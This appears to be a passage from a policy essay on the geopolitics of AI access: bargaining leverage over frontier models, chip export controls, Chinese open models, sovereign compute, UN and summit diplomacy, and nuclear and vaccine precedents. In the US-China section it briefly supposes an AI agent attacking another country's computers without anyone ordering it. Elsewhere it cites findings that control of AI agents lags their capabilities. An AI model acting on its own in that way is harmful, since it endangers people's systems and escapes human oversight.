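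Switching costs raise the limit. Once firms have built their software and procedures around one model, moving to another takes time and money:

most the supplier can extract = value of access − value of substitute + cost of switching

| Value of substitute | Cost of switching | Most the supplier can extract |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 85 | 0 | 15 |
| 85 | 20 | 35 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 |

Dependence builds up through use, so a supplier can offer cheap access at first, wait until leaving would be expensive for its customers, and then ask for more. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that Nazi Germany had gained influence over its smaller neighbours in a similar way, by becoming a trading partner they could not easily replace.

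These numbers are upper limits. The supplier also loses a customer if talks fail, so the two sides might split the 40. Competition can push the price down further, as it has for most AI users so far. But a government can order all its developers to withhold access at once, which gives it more leverage than any single developer has. It can also ask for things other than money. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, American officials pressed G42 to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems.

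A short lead is worth much more if it lasts. Suppose the frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country, the best open model is worth 60, and open models will match today's frontier in four months. If the frontier stands still, a country that loses access to it loses a third of 40, or about 13, before open models catch up. If the frontier keeps moving and open models never get closer, the country loses 40 every year. The loss also depends on the task. A firm that drafts contracts can probably manage with a model from four months ago, but a bank might not if criminals are attacking it with the newest one.

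Threats also make buyers cautious. Suppose the frontier model costs 30, the substitute is worth 60, and an unexpected cut-off would force the country to spend another 60 on switching. If nothing goes wrong, the country gains 10 a year from choosing the frontier model. If p is the chance of a cut-off at the start of the year, its expected gain is:

10 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 10 − 70p

The country's expected gain from buying access is negative once the risk of a cut-off exceeds about 14 percent. If access were free, the country would accept a risk of up to 40 percent. A supplier that charges nearly all it can will therefore lose customers over a fairly small risk of a cut-off, and a government that often uses its leverage will have less of it later.

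### American controls and exports

The United States has used chips as its main chokepoint. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted their own equipment exports. Epoch AI finds that these controls limit the main ways Huawei could increase production. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to relax the controls by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

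China also has leverage. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. Within weeks, China and the United States each agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

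In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to the whole world with its AI diffusion rule. The rule let 18 close partners buy chips fairly freely, barred sales to China, Russia and others, and capped most remaining countries at about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 unless they made special arrangements. The capped group included India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries.

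Two months later President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, with help from federal lenders. The diffusion rule used scarcity as leverage, while the exports programme makes American AI easier to get and, in time, harder to give up. A complete package is harder to replace than a chip, because a country that replaces the model may also have to replace the applications and retrain the people who use them.

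The Gulf states have bargained more successfully than most buyers because American companies want their energy and money. Developers plan a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. The chips stay on Gulf territory, but the United States controls further sales. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

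### China's open models and draft controls

Chinese developers have reduced American leverage by giving other countries a better outside option. Rhodium Group argues that China concentrated on cheap open-weight models close to the frontier largely because US controls limited its computing power. If so, the controls strengthened the American bargaining position against China but weakened it with countries that can use Chinese models instead. In the bargaining example, the American supplier loses whenever the open model improves, even if no one in China earns anything from the improvement.

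China may benefit in other ways. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for the US Congress, argues that open models lower the cost of using AI in factories, logistics and robotics, where China is already strong. That would add to the kind of power Ding describes. Foreign firms that build on Chinese models may also buy Chinese cloud services and equipment.

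China has little power to threaten users of its open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it could still withhold future ones. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a 2026 AsiaOne article, reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

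The draft would not affect today's open models, but it would let officials decide which new ones are released. An open model worth 85 next to today's frontier could be worth only 60 once the frontier advances. Countries that rely on Chinese models to limit American leverage therefore need China or someone else to keep releasing new ones. If China stopped, their outside option would be weaker but would still exist, because they could use Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, or models from the French company Mistral.

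### Sovereign and pooled compute

Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and data centres under their own control. The European Union, for instance, plans to support a few AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* (2026) describes these as Europe's response to American companies' spending and Chinese state investment.

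A European data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on the United States and Taiwan, but an embargo would reduce its capacity only gradually. A country that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would lose about a fifth of its capacity in the first year of an embargo on new ones, whereas a foreign cloud provider could cut off all the capacity it supplies in a day. Owning the chips gives a government time to find another supplier or negotiate.

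Few countries can afford to do this on a large scale. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and recommends that allied democracies work together. It finds that a data centre's returns depend more on how quickly it is connected to power than on energy prices or tax incentives. Governments short of money could therefore still help by approving sites and grid connections faster.

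The bargaining example also shows why countries might pool their money. Suppose a good open model would cost 200 a year to develop and keep up to date, and would raise the value of each country's substitute from 60 to 85. Each country would then have to give up at most 15 for frontier access instead of 40, a gain of up to 25. No country would pay 200 by itself for that, but if ten shared the cost, each would pay 20. With fewer than eight, each would pay more than it could gain. But an open model also helps countries that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay.

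### Where wide use helps and where it adds dependence

Wider use of AI can make a country both stronger and more dependent. If a country doubles its use, the value of frontier access might rise from 100 to 200, and the value of the substitute from 60 to 120. The most a supplier can extract then rises from 40 to 80, but the country can still count on 120 if it loses access, which is more than the 100 it had at best before. Switching costs can reverse this advantage. If moving to the substitute costs more than 60, a cut-off leaves the country worse off that year than a cut-off would have before it doubled its use.

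Using AI strengthens a country most when people build skills and resources that work with any model, such as engineering expertise, digital records and better-organised firms. Dependence grows most when a tax office or electricity company builds its systems around one foreign developer's agents and keeps its data on that developer's servers. Governments can reduce this risk by requiring contractors to support more than one model and to test switching suppliers before they need to.

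Using little AI does not do much to protect a country's bargaining position. An open-weight model may be worth 60 to a country with engineers and data centres but only 20 to one with few of either, so the second country has a worse outside option even though it uses AI less. It also has less to offer or withhold, because a developer loses many paying customers if it loses access to the European market but almost none if it leaves a country where hardly anyone can afford a subscription. Poor countries that use little AI are therefore likely to have weak bargaining positions even if nobody tries to exploit them. Cheap open models will help them most where people have the skills and equipment to run them.

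## How the diffusion gap shapes international AI governance

A poor country with little to offer AI developers can still seek access to AI through international agreements. It has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States. But countries at the frontier of AI and countries far behind want different things from such agreements, partly because they fear different harms.

### Why frontier and lagging states disagree

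The most capable models come from the United States and China, so their governments are usually the first to face a model that can, for example, help someone break into a power company's network. They worry about criminals misusing such a model, about losing control of AI agents, and about each other. All three give them reasons to limit who gets the best models.

Most other governments worry more immediately that their people will get AI late, be unable to afford it or lack the skills to use it. They also fear having to follow rules that other countries wrote. If a treaty required every developer of a large model to spend $20 million on safety tests, a leading American company could easily afford it, but a university in Nairobi would have to give up its own model and rely on foreign ones.

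Before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is roughly what we should expect, since most UN members are far behind the frontier.

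The two sides still have some interests in common. Hackers with AI tools will find it easier to attack a hospital that has no security team, so poor countries need safety too. American and Chinese developers also want foreign customers.

### How expected speed changes the terms

What each side will accept depends on how long it expects the gap to last.

| | Expects dangerous capabilities to spread slowly | Expects them to spread quickly |
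|---|---|---|
| Frontier state | Can wait, because its lead gives it leverage for years | Wants safeguards in many countries soon, but has less to offer in return |
| Lagging state | Wants firm promises of access now and will accept conditions | Can wait for open-weight models, and wants help with defence |

Suppose the newest model gives a country 10 more units of benefit a month than the best open-weight model, but to get it the country must accept inspections whose burden equals 60 units. The country should refuse if open models will catch up in four months, because access would bring only 40 units, but accept if they will take two years, because access would bring 240. An agreement covering every future model would be worth more, because the country would gain 10 units a month for as long as the newest models stayed ahead of open ones. Lagging states therefore have good reason to ask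 for long-term commitments.

A short lag also reduces the frontier state's benefit from a deal. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model four months later, the inspections protect it for only four months. A deal is easiest when the frontier state expects fast diffusion and the lagging state expects slow diffusion. The frontier state is in no hurry if both expect diffusion to be slow. If both expect it to be fast, the lagging state has little reason to accept conditions.

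AI has spread quickly so far, but poor countries use it much less intensively than rich ones. This gives negotiators more reason to focus on skills, electricity and computing power than on permission to use chatbots.

### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussion among governments and others. The Dialogue is supposed to reflect the priorities of all nations, not only the most technologically advanced, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026).

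The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It traced the AI divide both to unequal access and to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

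Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

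The session ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could do a lot for development if countries build "capacity, not access alone".
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, so closing them will take sustained investment.
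- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout AI's life cycle.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone.

On access, this is close to what lagging states asked for, but it includes no sums, donors or deadlines. On safety, the four areas specifically include harm to children but not large-scale misuse or loss of control, the frontier states' main fears, even though safe and secure AI was one of the session's four themes.

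The UN may have little time to turn these points into commitments, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Even so, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking.

### Plans to build capacity

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity. The same year, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, recommended a global fund for AI. Guterres later set a target of $3 billion for such a fund. If Carnegie's estimate for 2026 is right, America's largest technology companies spend that much on computing clusters in less than two days.

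Money alone would not give lagging states much influence over safety rules. A government that can't test a model has to trust tests by the developer or another government. Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads a Shanghai AI institute, told the Geneva session that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. He also saw AI agents as widening the gap, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Xinhua report (王 and 陈, 2026).

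### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The endorsers "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote affordable access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. On safety, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Both are non-binding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times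 in the declaration, which is about two pages long.

The Bletchley declaration of 2023 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi text contains no such warning, no requirement to test models and no limit on what developers may release. The United States and Britain signed it after refusing to sign the declaration of the previous summit, held in Paris in 2025. The lack of obligations probably made signing easier, so the long list of endorsers is weak evidence that frontier and lagging states agree on anything difficult.

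### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania were among those that signed later that month, according to Fudan University (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

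The organisation's aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems. Its main functions are to align technical standards, help systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. China presents the organisation as a way for developing countries to build their own AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said every country should gain the basic ability to develop AI independently (李 and 谢, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

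This is closer to what lagging states say they want than anything the United States has offered. But the official accounts of the agreement don't specify how much computing power or money members will get, or what safety tests they must carry out. Participants at a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also suggested that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

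The United States has a rival grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, and the United States and 34 other countries had signed a separate statement in favour of using AI for growth. Washington's hold on Fable 5 showed Pax Silica members how quickly they could lose access to American frontier models. Many of them, including rich allies, now want assurances that they will keep that access, the kind of guarantee that poor countries also want.

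### The US-China talks

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text says "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other of threats before the visit. The published agreement does not require either side to do so.

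An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

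None of the terms announced from the US-China talks limits which models either country may build or release, and none concerns access for anyone else. So far, the UN meetings have dealt mostly with access to AI, while the US-China talks have dealt mostly with its dangers. Trading access for safety commitments would require negotiating both together.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

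The safeguards have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded some allies not to build bombs.

The promised benefits have been less impressive. About thirty countries operate nuclear power stations, most of them rich or very large. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has helped many poorer countries with cancer treatment and crop breeding, but it depends on voluntary contributions for much of this work. The nuclear powers still have some 12,000 warheads.

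Suppliers also tightened the terms after the treaty came into force. India, which had not signed, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed a group to restrict sensitive technology, and treaty members in good standing found some equipment harder to buy. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had still not signed. Lagging states could reasonably conclude that a promise of access is worth little if suppliers can later change its terms.

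Help with peaceful technology can also make weapons easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Frontier states could object on the same grounds to teaching foreign engineers how to train and modify powerful models.

### The vaccine precedent

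COVID-19 vaccine distribution shows that promises of access can fall short when they are not backed by an enforceable exchange. In 2020 governments and health organisations set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped fewer than 1 billion. By then about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

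Rich countries had bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines directly from manufacturers. COVAX relied heavily on India's Serum Institute, and India halted most vaccine exports in March 2021 as infections surged at home. Governments had made few binding promises to COVAX's poorest members, so both problems could arise without anyone breaking one.

Permission to copy a vaccine did not quickly expand production either. Moderna said in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. In early 2022, the South African company Afrigen made a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help, but it still needed trials and a factory. By the time Afrigen could have produced vaccines in volume, demand had collapsed.

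### What an AI bargain could contain

AI should be easier to share than vaccines because an open model can be copied without taking it from anyone else, and it works as soon as it is running on suitable hardware. But the computing power needed to run models is scarce. If demand for AI agents exceeds the supply of chips, developers will probably serve the customers who pay most, much as vaccine makers did. A promise of AI access should therefore specify computing power as well as the right to use a model.

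Safeguards are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and check that a reactor's fuel is still there. Nobody can count the copies of an open model or recall them if it proves dangerous, and people can often remove its built-in restrictions with a little further training. Civilian and harmful uses are also harder to separate, since the skills engineers use to find and fix flaws in a bank's software also help thieves.

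Developers can cut off users of a hosted model but not users of an open-weight model, so frontier states will probably prefer to offer hosted access, while lagging states have reason to hold out for open weights.

It is also unclear what most lagging states could give in return. Sweden, Japan and West Germany could all have built nuclear weapons, so their promise not to was valuable. Few countries could train a frontier model, so the rest would give up nothing by promising not to, and their promise would reassure nobody. Lagging states could more usefully prosecute AI-assisted crime, report incidents and allow checks on large data centres they host. Restraint matters most from countries whose companies release strong open models, above all China. Without it, an agreement between the United States and the Global South would protect the United States only for the few months that those models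 trail the frontier.

A modest bargain could avoid some of these problems. Developers could give everyone hosted access, offer defenders in poor countries early access to models with strong cyber abilities, and publish weights after a fixed period unless tests revealed a serious danger. The fixed period would matter to lagging states because they would know when the restriction was due to end. But someone would have to judge the test results, and countries that distrust each other may not accept the same judge.

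### Diffusion, restriction or adaptation

Behind these negotiations lies a disagreement about whether dangerous capabilities should spread at all.

Supporters of wide diffusion argue that a few governments and companies shouldn't decide who benefits from AI. They also see broad access as a check on power, since a government with the only strong model could use it to spy on opponents or coerce other countries. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that trying to stop the spread of AI would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Wide access also lets more people find faults and build defences. But it doesn't stop the rare person who wants to cause mass harm, and biological attacks may be much easier to launch than to defend against. A four-month-old model is also a weak check on a rival with the newest model and a hundred times as much computing power.

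Supporters of restriction focus on that rare attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and recommends keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their models. If one successful attack could kill millions, even a short delay might be very valuable. But as the same capability gets cheaper, restrictions have to cover more each year, from a few laboratories at first to ordinary computers eventually.

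Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes this objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She proposes preparing for a capability's spread during its "adaptation buffer", the period between its first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, describes how society could prepare by making harmful use less likely, stopping it from doing harm, or limiting the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted hacking, this could mean prosecuting attackers, fixing software and keeping backups.

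Adaptation works only if the buffer is long enough to build a defence. If defenders start work when a capability first appears, people are exposed for the time it takes to build the defence minus the length of the buffer. The building times in this table are rough illustrations.

| Defence | Months to build | Months exposed with a 4-month head start | With a 7-month head start | With a 24-month head start |
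|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a widely used program | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace old software in hospitals | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Build vaccine factories | 36 | 32 | 29 | 12 |

Open models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity, which is long enough to fix important flaws but far too short to replace old systems or build factories. Developers can give defenders more time by giving them a model before its public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Governments have to start slower defences before the dangerous model exists, based on forecasts.

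Early access to advanced AI is also unequal. If it goes mainly to American organisations, a Ghanaian bank may only start preparing when attackers do, and it probably has fewer engineers. An adaptation period can therefore protect rich countries while leaving poor ones exposed for longer. Giving security teams in poor countries early access would cost developers little, and it would help rich countries too, since criminals often attack from compromised computers in other countries.

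A short lag weakens the pure versions of both other positions. Restriction delays access by only months, so its value depends on what defenders do in that time. Lagging states also lose little from a brief delay at today's growth rates. According to Comin and Mestieri's formula, a country whose technology always trailed the frontier by four months would have an income less than 1 percent lower than with no lag if the frontier grew by 2 percent a year, but about 10 percent lower if it grew by 30 percent. Short, fixed delays for models with clearly dangerous abilities therefore seem a reasonable compromise at today's growth rates. The case for longer restrictions is strongest for biological weapons, where defences take years and a single failure could be catastrophic.

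### Rules through market access

A government with a large market can impose rules on companies elsewhere without an international agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the European Union does it. Companies that want European customers must follow European rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models regardless of who built them. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

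How far such rules spread depends on whether a company can confine them to Europe. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI restored access within about a month by adding an age check for Italians and a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU. A safety test before release is harder to confine. If OpenAI tests a model to meet EU rules and sells the same model in Nigeria, Nigerians benefit from the test without having to negotiate for it.

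A short lag both strengthens and weakens the EU's regulatory power. It makes the threat to exclude a model more credible, because European firms could switch to one only a few months behind. But it also lets people who dislike the rules easily download an alternative released elsewhere. Stopping those downloads is much harder for the EU than fining a company that sells in Europe.

Most lagging states cannot copy this approach alone. A developer will spend $50 million on compliance to stay in a market that earns it $1 billion a year, but not to stay in one that earns it $2 million. Poor countries could adopt the same rules as a group, or accept tests that companies already carry out for Europe, so that compliance costs almost nothing extra. European rules are less help with access, because the EU can require a developer to make its model safer for Europeans but has little reason to make the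 developer offer that model cheaply in Malawi.
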